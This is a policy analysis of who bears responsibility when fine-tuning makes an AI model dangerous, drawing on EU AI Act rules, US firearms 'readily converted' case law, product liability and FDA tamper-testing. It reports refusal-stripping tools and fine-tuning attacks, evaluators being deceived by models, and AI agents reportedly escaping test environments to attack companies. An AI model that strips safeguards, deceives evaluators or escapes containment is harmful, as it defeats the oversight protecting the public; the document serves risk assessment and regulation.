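The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the rules on testing. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the work on it. Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

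Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers capability elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk that evaluators fail to bring out a model's full capabilities or that the model deceives them during the test. The methods must also match the capabilities of potential misusers and how the provider expects people to use the model. Fine-tuning is one example of these methods, along with better prompts, tools, scaffolding and more computing time for each answer.

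The rule on misuse actors resembles the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The summary includes no amount of money or computing power, so evaluators have to choose B here too. Fine-tuning is only an example, so a signatory could also argue that prompts and tools were enough for a particular model.

That argument is weak whenever outsiders can train the model, and training by customers is part of the expected use of a fine-tuning service. Applied this way, the Code would cover the hosted services that Tse and colleagues' rule for closed models handles badly.

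### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

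On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the questions were about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission was still analysing the replies to its first requests and could open investigations later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the two companies had changed their risk assessments after the incidents.

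None of this is about customers' fine-tuning. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not announced that anyone had become a provider by crossing the one-third threshold, or ruled on whether a company's elicitation met the Code. Its questions about outside evaluations come closest to the subject, since a company answering fully might say whether the evaluators trained the model. The Commission may also have raised fine-tuning in private, because it describes technical talks with providers as its first tool of choice.

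In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their evaluation results and use of computing power, because the strictest duties currently depend on companies' own declarations. The one-third threshold has the same weakness, since usually only the companies involved know how much compute went into the original training and the modification.

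## Firearms law and the "readily converted" standard

The compute thresholds in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines determine who is responsible for a modified model, but they have little to do with how easily someone can make a model dangerous. American firearms law is more relevant to that problem. Since 1968, Congress has classed some objects by what a person could turn them into, and courts have had to decide how much work the conversion can take before an object no longer qualifies.

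### Two phrases and what they trigger

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, a firearm includes any weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive", according to the U.S. Code. Congress expressly included starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events. An object that meets this definition isn't banned, but anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms needs a federal licence and must keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Makers and importers must also add serial numbers.

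The consequences are harsher under the National Firearms Act, which defines a machine gun to include any weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically with a single pull of the trigger (U.S. Code). Private ownership of machine guns is illegal with some exceptions, and the government can seize an unregistered one.

"Restored" and "converted" differ slightly in meaning. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces both laws, once interpreted "readily restored" as covering weapons that used to fire automatically but no longer do. Restoring such a weapon resembles fine-tuning that brings back something the developer suppressed, such as willingness to answer. A starter gun has never fired a bullet, so converting it is more like capability training.

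### Eight factors

ATF's 2022 rule, *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms*, defined "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way possible, and listed eight factors. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterpart in fine-tuning, which is an interpretation because ATF was writing about guns.

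| Factor | What ATF considers | Nearest counterpart in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the work takes | Hours of preparation and training |
| Ease | How difficult it is | Failed runs before one succeeds |
| Expertise | Knowledge and skills required | Skill in machine learning and in the dangerous field |
| Equipment | Tools required | Chips and training software |
| Parts | Whether more parts are needed, and how easy they are to get | Training data and graders |
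| Expense | Cost | Price of computing, data and staff |
| Scope | How much of the object has to change | Amount of training |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would damage or destroy the object | Whether the model keeps its general ability |

Most of these factors would fit easily into an attacker budget. Feasibility isn't part of the budget, but it corresponds to the general-ability scores in tamper-resistance tests.

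ATF gave the factors no weights and set no limit on any of them. *The ATF Moves To Unilaterally Define What a Gun Is*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls the test "incredibly vague" and objects that the cases ATF cited put the line somewhere between eight hours in a machine shop and the work of a master gunsmith with tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment.

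### How much work the courts have allowed

*United States v. 16,179 Molso Italian .22 Caliber Winlee Derringer* (1971) was an easy early case. A trial judge had condemned 16,179 starter pistols that Goodwin Lee had imported from Italy. Lumbard, writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the pistols were readily convertible because they could be made to fire live ammunition within three to twelve minutes.

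According to the Second Circuit, Lee had a letter recommending a more expensive model that would be much harder to alter, but he ordered more than 20,000 of another model and none of the recommended one. The recommended model was in effect tamper-resistant.

The Sixth Circuit considered a harder case in 2006, involving a rifle that ATF agents had seized from William Alverson. The rifle was semi-automatic, meaning it fired one shot for each pull of the trigger, but its maker had built it using a major component from an M14 machine gun. ATF estimated that converting it to automatic fire would take about 45 minutes. Alverson's expert estimated two to three hours with handmade parts, or four to six hours to the manufacturer's specifications.

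In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14*, Moore (2006) assumed the work would take six hours, because the trial court had decided the case without a trial and the appeals court therefore had to view the evidence in Alverson's favour. Moore still ruled against him, holding that six hours met the "readily" standard, partly because another appeals court had ruled in 1973 that a rifle needing eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop was a machine gun. Eight hours is 160 times as long as the three minutes at the lower end of the starter-pistol range, though the two cases involved different statutes.

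Judge Griffin dissented, arguing that common sense showed that work taking more than four to six hours could not be "ready". Moore replied that this depended on what was being restored. She wrote that a car that took ten hours and $500 to restore would probably count as readily restored, but a skateboard that took the same work probably would not.

Moore's comparison is a sensible reading of "readily" but a poor guide to danger. If a model cost $100 million to train, a $1 million tuning run is only 1% of that, so by her reasoning the model might count as readily converted. But very few attackers have $1 million to spend, regardless of what the original training cost.

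Courts have also disagreed about whose skill to assume. A federal court in Florida suggested a reasonably skilled, but not necessarily expert, worker with commonly available tools. The Ninth Circuit had earlier considered what the particular defendant knew about converting guns. Moore noted that this approach would only have strengthened the case against Alverson, an expert gunsmith. In *Kelly v. United States*, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the defendants objected to a court's reliance on what a person with relevant technical expertise could do. Anyone assessing an AI model's risk has to make the same choice, and the result for the same model would be very different if they assume a trained machine-learning engineer rather than a novice.

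An object can also meet the standard when parts are missing. In an unpublished 1993 decision that Moore cites, the Sixth Circuit held that a gun could be readily restored although it lacked a necessary part, because the part was for sale on the open market. For a model that lacks some knowledge, the equivalent of that part would be training data that anyone can download, such as public protein data.

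### The Supreme Court and the parts kit

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), considered kits for building guns at home. Some sellers argued that the kits were not firearms and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF's 2022 rule extended the Gun Control Act's requirements to kits that a buyer could readily complete.

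The main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit used common tools and instructions from public videos to make a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven of the nine justices, compared the kit to a starter gun, which someone without special knowledge can convert in less than an hour. He reasoned that because Congress had named starter guns in the statute, converting one must count as ready conversion, and so must building the kit, which took no more time, skill or equipment.

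The U.S. Supreme Court rejected only the challengers' claim that the Act could never cover a parts kit or an unfinished frame. Gorsuch compared the general problem to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. At some point a kit is too incomplete or too hard to assemble for the Act to cover it, but the Court didn't say where that point is.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that a kit isn't a weapon until someone turns it into one, and that Congress had listed starter guns as a special exception that doesn't extend to kits. He also warned that if an object counts as whatever someone might convert it into, millions of ordinary semi-automatic AR-15 rifles might count as machine guns. Gorsuch answered that machine guns fall under a different statute with different wording, and that the government had said AR-15 receivers weren't machine guns.

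Justice Samuel Alito dissented mainly because he doubted that the majority had used the right legal test, but he agreed that the rule was valid for a kit as nearly complete as this one. So eight of the nine justices accepted that the law could treat such a kit as a firearm before anyone finished it. They had more difficulty with less complete objects.

### California's convertible pistols

California has gone further by restricting sales of finished, working guns because owners can easily alter them. Assembly Bill 1127, enacted on October 10, 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 1127*, 2025), covers semi-automatic pistols that a small add-on device can turn into machine guns. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a July 2025 version describes a ban on sales by licensed dealers. Many of the affected pistols are Glocks or close imitations.

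Newsom signed this gun law a year after vetoing SB 1047. The federal government's objection to it is similar to one AI companies could make. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration sues California over 'Glock ban' law targeting machine gun pistols* (2026), the Justice Department sued on July 1, 2026, the day the law took effect. It argued that California can't ban a legal gun just because someone might illegally alter it, any more than it could ban ordinary shotguns because people can illegally shorten them. The conversion devices are already illegal.

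California's case rests partly on how often people convert the guns. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal authorities recovered 11,088 conversion devices from crime scenes between 2019 and 2023. State officials deny that the law bans Glocks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026). They say it directs manufacturers to redesign their guns to be harder to convert, which is in effect a requirement for tamper resistance.

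On July 9, a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. Legal Newsline's *Judge nixes Trump DOJ's bid for quick block on California 'Glock Ban'* reports that she doubted whether the Justice Department could bring this kind of suit under the statute it relied on, and that she did not rule on whether the law violates the Second Amendment. As of mid-July 2026, California could therefore enforce the law while the case continued. According to Assemblymember Gabriel's office (2026), gun-rights groups had brought an earlier suit but voluntarily dismissed it, and New York, Connecticut and Maryland have passed similar laws.

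### How far the comparison works for AI

In the notation used for tamper resistance, a court applying "readily" estimates E*(M, T), the least effort that reaches the threshold T. ATF's 21-minute test gave an upper limit on that effort for the kit. When two competent experts disagree, the lower estimate should usually matter more, because an attacker will use the quicker method. Moore used the higher estimate only because the procedure required it, and that procedure doesn't bind an AI assessor.

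If time were the only test, removing a model's refusals would often count as ready conversion. Murphy and colleagues took less than an hour to produce a version of GPT-4.1 that no longer refused, about as long as it takes to convert a starter gun. A "readily converted" standard for models would therefore cover much cheap fine-tuning, but probably not training on the scale of OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

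The part of ATF's rule most relevant to a company that sells customization may be one that the U.S. Supreme Court left undecided. When ATF classifies an unfinished frame, it can consider the tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller supplies with it. Thomas objected that a tool lying next to a piece of metal doesn't change the metal. That is a fair point about the meaning of "frame", but the tool clearly reduces the buyer's work. Similarly, a fine-tuning service leaves a closed model's weights as they were but gives the customer the means to change how the model behaves.

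The comparison is weaker when it comes to purpose. Gorsuch relied on the fact that the kit's intended function was obvious, even from its name, and he noted that the Gun Control Act doesn't reach industrial tools that happen to fire a projectile. A language model is closer to the industrial tool, because the same model can help with tax returns, chemistry homework and malware, and a customer may fine-tune it for any of them. If the law treated every tunable model as a weapon, nearly all the people it burdened would be harmless. An AI rule would have to specify a particular dangerous capability and a level of it, which is harder than checking whether a gun fires.

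Copying is a more serious problem for the comparison with guns. If a rifle takes six hours to convert, a thousand rifles take 6,000 hours, and each owner needs the skill or has to find someone who has it. One person can spend six hours tuning an open-weight model and then let a thousand others download the result. The effort required of an average user limits how many guns people convert, but it hardly matters once a skilled person has published the tuned weights. The comparison is closer for a hosted service, where the provider keeps the tuned model. The difference has also become less clear-cut because 3D printing has made gun conversion devices cheap and widely available, though somebody still has to make each one.

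Courts also have the advantage that an expert can take the object apart. ATF examined Alverson's rifle after seizing it, and his expert could give a competing estimate. An AI developer has to predict before release what other people will later manage to do with the model, perhaps using methods not yet invented, and it can't find this out by inspecting the weights.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the majority, noted that a manufacturer unsure whether a product counts as a firearm can submit it to ATF for a decision. This partly answers Justice Brett Kavanaugh's worry, in his separate opinion, that an honest business might struggle to tell which kits the law covers. A similar practice would suit AI better, and a developer could let a testing institute fine-tune a model before release, with an agreed budget and threshold.

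## Product law and foreseeable modification

Firearms law sets conditions on a sale before anyone gets hurt, while product liability law usually applies after an injury, when a court decides who pays for it. Many of these cases involve a machine that the buyer altered, and American courts disagree about whether the manufacturer should pay if it could have foreseen the alteration.

### The American starting point

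Many American courts began from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 402A, which LSU Law reproduces, imposes strict liability: a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care. The rule applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold", and the product does reach the user that way.

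The Institute expressed no opinion on two matters that would be central to a lawsuit over a fine-tuned model. One was liability for a product that the seller expects someone to change substantially before it reaches the user, which describes a model sold for customization. The other was liability for harm to people who aren't users, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

The American Law Institute has since replaced section 402A with rules that separate manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturer can win on design and still lose on warnings, as happened in one of the cases below. The cases all involve physical equipment, and whether American courts will treat a language model as a product is a separate question.

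### A hole in the safety gate

In October 1971, a plastic-moulding machine caught the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. Reed-Prentice had sold the machine with a gate covering the moulds and an interlock that kept it from running while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The machine could then run with the gate closed while a worker reached in through the hole.

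Reed-Prentice knew about this. Before the sale, its representatives had seen holes in two identical machines at the plant. In a letter, the company complained about the practice but refused to change the gate. A jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40% of the liability.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), Chief Judge Cooke of the New York Court of Appeals threw out a verdict against the manufacturer. He held that a manufacturer isn't liable for its design when someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's control and the alteration causes the injury, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The manufacturer has to sell a product that is safe when sold, but doesn't have to make one that is impossible to abuse.

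Judge Fuchsberg dissented. He thought Reed-Prentice was negligent to hand over a machine it knew the customer would misuse, and negligent not to warn the workers. Plastic Jewel had already bought three such machines and cut the same hole in each. According to expert testimony, Reed-Prentice could have made the machine safe for making beads with a $200 set of two-handed controls or a different gate for $400 to $500. Either change would have added less than 2% to the machine's $28,000 price.

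Under Cooke's rule, a court judges a design by the product as sold, which for a model is C(M). The developer of an open-weight model could use the rule to argue that people who download the model are responsible for what they do to its refusals. A company that sells hosted fine-tuning would find it harder to make that argument, because Cooke's defence covers changes made after the product leaves the manufacturer's "possession and control", and a hosted model never does.

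New York's courts have also narrowed the defence. In a 1986 case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard, the state's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable if it purposefully built the product to work without the guard. Someone harmed by a tuned model would probably argue that a fine-tuning service fits this description if it lets customers train refusals away. The provider would reply that it sells fine-tuning for tone and formatting.

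A later exception may matter more for models. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, a New York Court of Appeals case, the owner of a post-hole digger had removed a plastic safety shield after years of use damaged it beyond repair. New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party’s Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* reports that the court let the case continue because the shield may have been defective. Qi and colleagues found that a model's refusals weaken after one pass through harmless training data, which looks a lot like a shield wearing out in ordinary use.

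### New Jersey asks what the manufacturer could foresee

Manuel Soler's employer had altered a die-casting machine that had no guard when Castmaster sold it. The operator originally pressed a button to start each cycle. The employer added a trip wire that started the cycles automatically and a safety gate that was supposed to cut the power when open. Soler reached in to free a stuck part, and the machine restarted and closed on his hand. His expert testified that Castmaster should have sold the machine with an interlocked gate, since even the original machine could start by accident.

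The trial judge in *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984) dismissed the case because the employer had made "an entirely different functional machine", but the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent it back for trial. Justice Handler wrote that a change is substantial only if it affects the product's danger, and that even a substantial change doesn't excuse the manufacturer if the original defect contributed to the accident. A manufacturer is also responsible for an alteration that it could have foreseen and could have prevented or made less dangerous. He left it to a jury to decide whether any of this applied to Castmaster.

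Soler's case differed from Robinson's partly in its facts. Reed-Prentice had fitted a working guard and Castmaster hadn't, so Castmaster might have lost in New York too. But the two courts also disagreed about the law. In *Brown v. United States Stove Co* (1984), which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided on the same day as Soler's case, Handler considered whether a design can be defective because it fails to prevent a foreseeable alteration, and criticised decisions like Cooke's for ignoring foreseeability.

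New Jersey's rule is closer to C*(M, B), except that the limit is what the manufacturer could foresee and prevent rather than a budget. It is easy to show that the removal of refusals is foreseeable, because researchers have described it publicly since 2023. Under New Jersey's model jury instructions, an alteration can be reasonably foreseeable even if the manufacturer didn't foresee that particular one. A developer therefore couldn't excuse itself just because nobody had published the attacker's exact method.

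The harder argument in an open-weight case would be that the developer could have prevented the harm. Enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard in the weights, so the developer could say that no better design was available. The injured person could answer that the developer could have filtered the training data or kept the weights private. A jury would then have to weigh the value of an open release against the danger.

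### The warning that survived the alteration

In 1993 Luis Liriano, who was 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard, but the supermarket had removed it. Hobart knew that customers were removing the guards, but it didn't begin putting warnings about this on new grinders until 1962, so this one had none.

The trial judge dismissed Liriano's claim about the design but let the jury decide whether Hobart should have warned users. The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket. After a partial retrial, a jury found Liriano one-third responsible.

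Hobart appealed, and in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998) the Second Circuit asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether a manufacturer protected from a design claim under *Robinson* can still be liable for failing to warn. The Court of Appeals said yes in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), reasoning that a warning costs much less than a tamper-resistant design, but it left the federal judges to apply the rule to Hobart. Under an earlier New York decision, a manufacturer may also have to warn about dangers it learns of after the sale.

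The Second Circuit ruled against Hobart in 1999. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), two lawyers, one of them in-house at 3M, describe its reasoning in a critical article, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. The judges thought a warning could help even if the danger was obvious, because it could tell the user that a safer alternative existed. They compared a road sign that announces a steep hill with one that also suggests a detour. They also let the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident unless Hobart showed otherwise.

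Bowbeer and Killoran object that Liriano couldn't read English and that another warning label on the grinder had disappeared by the time of the accident. These are good reasons to doubt that a label would have saved his hand, but weaker reasons for not putting one on, since other users could read it.

A useful warning from a model provider would tell customers that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the model's refusals, that the published safety scores don't apply to the tuned model, and that they should rerun the safety tests. It would also name a safer alternative, such as keeping the provider's output filter on. The company in Qi and colleagues' example, which tunes a chatbot for high-school students, could act on such a warning. But a warning would not stop an attacker who tunes the model to remove its refusals.

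A continuing duty would be much easier to meet for a hosted service, because the provider knows its customers and can write to them when it learns of a new problem. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has the weights.

### Europe's new directive

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer runs it on a device or reaches it through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the injured person still has to show a defect. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to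 write the rules into national law.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market or into service is treated as its manufacturer, and the modified product counts as newly supplied. DataGuidance notes that the same principle applies to changes made through software updates or an AI system's continuous learning. So a start-up that retrains a 2025 model and sells the result in 2027 could be liable under the new rules, even though the original came out before they applied.

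Where product-safety law has no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the kind of hazard. If a developer's assessment considered customers' fine-tuning, a customer who does that fine-tuning might therefore not become the manufacturer, in which case the developer remains responsible. A developer that left fine-tuning out of its assessment to avoid this responsibility would be taking a legal risk, because courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether a product is defective.

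Control matters here, as it did in New York. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product, but not if the cause was a modification within its control. That includes modifications it authorised others to make. A provider that accepts a customer's training file, runs the training and hosts the resulting model would struggle to argue that the modification was outside its control.

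Open-weight developers may be exempt, because the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Releasing a model for free isn't enough to qualify. Thinking Machines gives away Inkling's weights but sells training on the model, which looks commercial. If a release qualifies and another company builds the model into a product it sells, that company can be liable for the model's defects.

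Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, so a company that loses a week's sales to a cyberattack would need a different legal claim.

### How the FDA has makers test tampering

American drug regulation has a closer equivalent to testing a model's worst-case variants. Some opioid painkillers are designed to be hard to abuse. In April 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids — Evaluation and Labeling*, which explains how a maker can support a claim of abuse deterrence on a drug's label. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't require every opioid to be abuse-deterrent.

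The FDA recommends three kinds of study before sale and one after. The last column of the table gives this report's interpretation of the nearest counterpart to each study for a model.

| Study | What the maker measures | Nearest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How much effort it takes to defeat the formulation | Fine-tuning attacks with increasing budgets |
| Pharmacokinetic | How much drug reaches the blood, and how fast, from a tampered product and an intact one | Scores on a dangerous task before and after tuning |
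| Clinical | How much experienced recreational users like the tampered product compared with an ordinary opioid | Trials of how much the tuned model helps people |
| After sale | Whether abuse, overdoses and deaths actually fall | Monitoring of misuse and of tuned versions in circulation |

The laboratory studies estimate something like E*(M, T), the least effort that defeats the protection. The FDA counts a property as abuse-deterrent if it meaningfully deters abuse, even if it doesn't fully prevent it. The comparison with an ordinary opioid shows how much of the result is due to the protection, as the comparison with the stripped model does in a tamper-resistance test.

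The study after sale checks whether people respond in ways the laboratory didn't predict. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER, an opioid that Endo had reformulated to make it harder to abuse. Data from actual use showed that people had shifted from snorting the drug to injecting it. A developer that hardens a model against one kind of attack could likewise miss a shift to another if it doesn't check what attackers do next.

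### Paying afterwards and testing beforehand

Liability can push a company to test its models, but the push is weakest for the worst harms. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $5 million test would reveal the danger in time to prevent it. The expected harm is $50 million, so the test is worth its price. But a company with only $1 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million, and it would skip the test if it considered only its liability.

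The injured person also has to trace the harm to the model, which may be impossible if the attacker used a fine-tuned copy on his own machines. Even if the person can trace it, the design claim could fail under Robinson because someone else had altered the model.

A court can examine one machine, one alteration and one injury after the fact, while an assessor has to consider every modification that people might make within some budget. Courts can therefore use a vague word like "foreseeable", but an assessor planning a test needs to know how many dollars, examples and training runs to allow.

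A developer that fine-tunes its model, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway has documented that it foresaw the harm, so its lawyers might prefer that it not run the test. New Jersey's rule gives them less reason to avoid testing, because the jury asks what a manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not this one tested for the danger.

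## How large an attacker's budget to assume

C*(M, B), the highest dangerous score anyone can get from model M with budget B, has no definite value until someone chooses B. A developer may find its model safe if it assumes an attacker has $200, but too dangerous to release if it assumes $1 million. Companies, lawmakers and regulators have all set limits that could serve as B, but for different purposes, and few gave a figure.

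### Whose resources each case assumes

| Case | Whose resources | What it limits | Who chose the limit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss test (Wallace and colleagues) | An expert attacker who can't build such a model from scratch | Money: a seven-figure sum for computing | OpenAI | Time, and retraining that other people have already done |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | The attacker in OpenAI's threat model | Nothing in figures | OpenAI | Any stated budget |
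| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | A realistic attacker | Infrastructure and information: nothing that needs large custom systems or secrets | Anthropic | Figures for money, compute and time |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The company that does the fine-tuning | Compute and money: 3×10^25 operations and $10 million | California's lawmakers | Data, skill and time |
| EU guidelines | Whoever modifies the model | Compute: a third of the original training | European Commission | Money, data, skill and time |
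| Open-weight framework (Tse and colleagues) | A well-resourced actor | Nothing in figures | Concordia AI and Z.AI | Time, and any stated budget |
| ATF's "readily" factors | The person converting the gun | Time, skill, equipment, parts and cost all count, with no fixed limit | ATF, then courts case by case | How much each factor counts |

In the table, only the gpt-oss test assumes an attacker has a sum of money to spend on fine-tuning. The figures in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines only divide responsibility between companies. Most fine-tuning falls below those figures, but an attacker budget has to cover the fine-tuning that people do.

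The EU's fallback threshold, for modifiers who can't estimate the original model's compute, can be much lower. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10^23 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. SB 1047's figures imply a price of about $1 for 10^18 operations, so a small team could cross that threshold for about $33,000.

Whether the limit is in operations or dollars also matters. As chips get cheaper, more people can afford a given number of operations, and a given number of dollars buys more training.

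None of the AI documents in the table limits the attacker's time, although time was the first of ATF's factors. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for three weeks or 57 chips for a year. Far more groups could get 57 chips than 1,000 without attracting attention, so a patient attacker may need much less hardware than the budget suggests.

A company that tests its own model usually also decides what kind of attacker to assume, and assuming a smaller budget makes the model look safer. OpenAI didn't take much advantage of this with gpt-oss, since it assumed an attacker with $1 million and a leading laboratory's training methods, which few real attackers have. But its framework would also have allowed it to assume a budget of $10,000.

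### One capable group is enough

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The examples in the last column are not theirs.

| Tier | Resources | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Ready-made software, published jailbreaks and other bypass tools; they don't modify the weights | A novice who downloads an "uncensored" model |
| Skilled developers | One server, with public tools for LoRA, fine-tuning and model editing | The attacks on models with filtered training data, for under $200 |
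| Professional teams | Engineers who can do full fine-tuning, build agents and optimise the whole system | A biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss for its business |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and compute comparable to a developer's | The attacker in the gpt-oss test |

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about helping novices, but a novice's budget is the wrong one to assume for open weights. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to run. A user with budget b can start from the best version anyone has published, so the score that matters for that user is

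the maximum of C*(M′, b) over M and every published variant M′.

Even when b is zero, this can be far above the released score.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the data they used to fine-tune gpt-oss. In their view, using that data helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. If an expert can fine-tune the model and publish the weights, it is also realistic to assume that a novice will have the expert's version.

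People already share altered models on a large scale. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* carries a Financial Times investigation from May 2026 into Heretic, a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that removes refusals. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times each on average. These are his own figures, and they may include repeated downloads by the same person or automated system. But even if he overstated the downloads tenfold, the average would still be hundreds per model.

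The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Tools like this also make the boundary of the lowest of the four tiers less clear, since an ordinary user can now modify the weights without understanding how the process works.

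The assessor should therefore assume that every user of an open-weight model has a version that doesn't refuse. There is less evidence about capability training. The download figures don't cover models that somebody has made better at biology or hacking, and a group that trained a model for an attack might prefer to keep it secret. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The biology start-up in METR's example might also publish a more capable model without meaning harm. The assumed budget for capability training should therefore match that of the best-equipped group that might plausibly publish its results, whatever its motives.

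### Hosted fine-tuning, where the provider sets much of the budget

On a hosted service, the provider sets the price, the size of the data file, the length of each training run and the training methods available. If it doesn't offer reinforcement learning, an attacker can't use it there, whatever their budget. The provider can't control the attacker's skill, private data or patience.

A fine-tuned model is also harder to share when the provider hosts it. An attacker can pass on his training file, but each recipient then has to get it past the provider's checks and pay for another run. If he shares access to his account instead, the provider can cut everyone off by closing it. A single customer's resources are therefore a more reasonable limit on the assumed budget than they are for open weights.

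If customers can't move tuned models between accounts, opening more accounts gives an attacker more training runs but not longer ones. With a limit of 500 training steps per account, ten accounts allow ten runs of 500 steps rather than one run of 5,000. The extra runs are still useful, because an attack that fails in one may succeed in another.

A provider can also monitor what customers do with the tuned model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers who monitor API traffic and stop risky enhancements might need less exhaustive testing and a smaller safety buffer. This is reasonable if the monitoring works, but the provider should test the monitoring before assuming a smaller attacker budget.

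### Expressing a gain as training compute

Davidson and colleagues also offer a way to compare what different budgets buy. Eight extra points on one test may be a much bigger improvement than eight points on another, so they convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with F operations and score it.
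2. Apply the enhancement to a model trained with F operations and score that.
3. Estimate F′, the number of operations needed to match the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide the two, so that CEG = F′ / F.

A better way of training a program that checks solutions to maths problems, for example, raised the score by about 8 points. With the older method, a model that had about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

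"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys ways to enhance a model after its initial training. Most had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning they improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some had a CEG above 20. Any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimates that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, so those shares would be about $500,000 and $5,000. The survey also covers better prompts and software around the model, so fine-tuning doesn't account for all of these gains.

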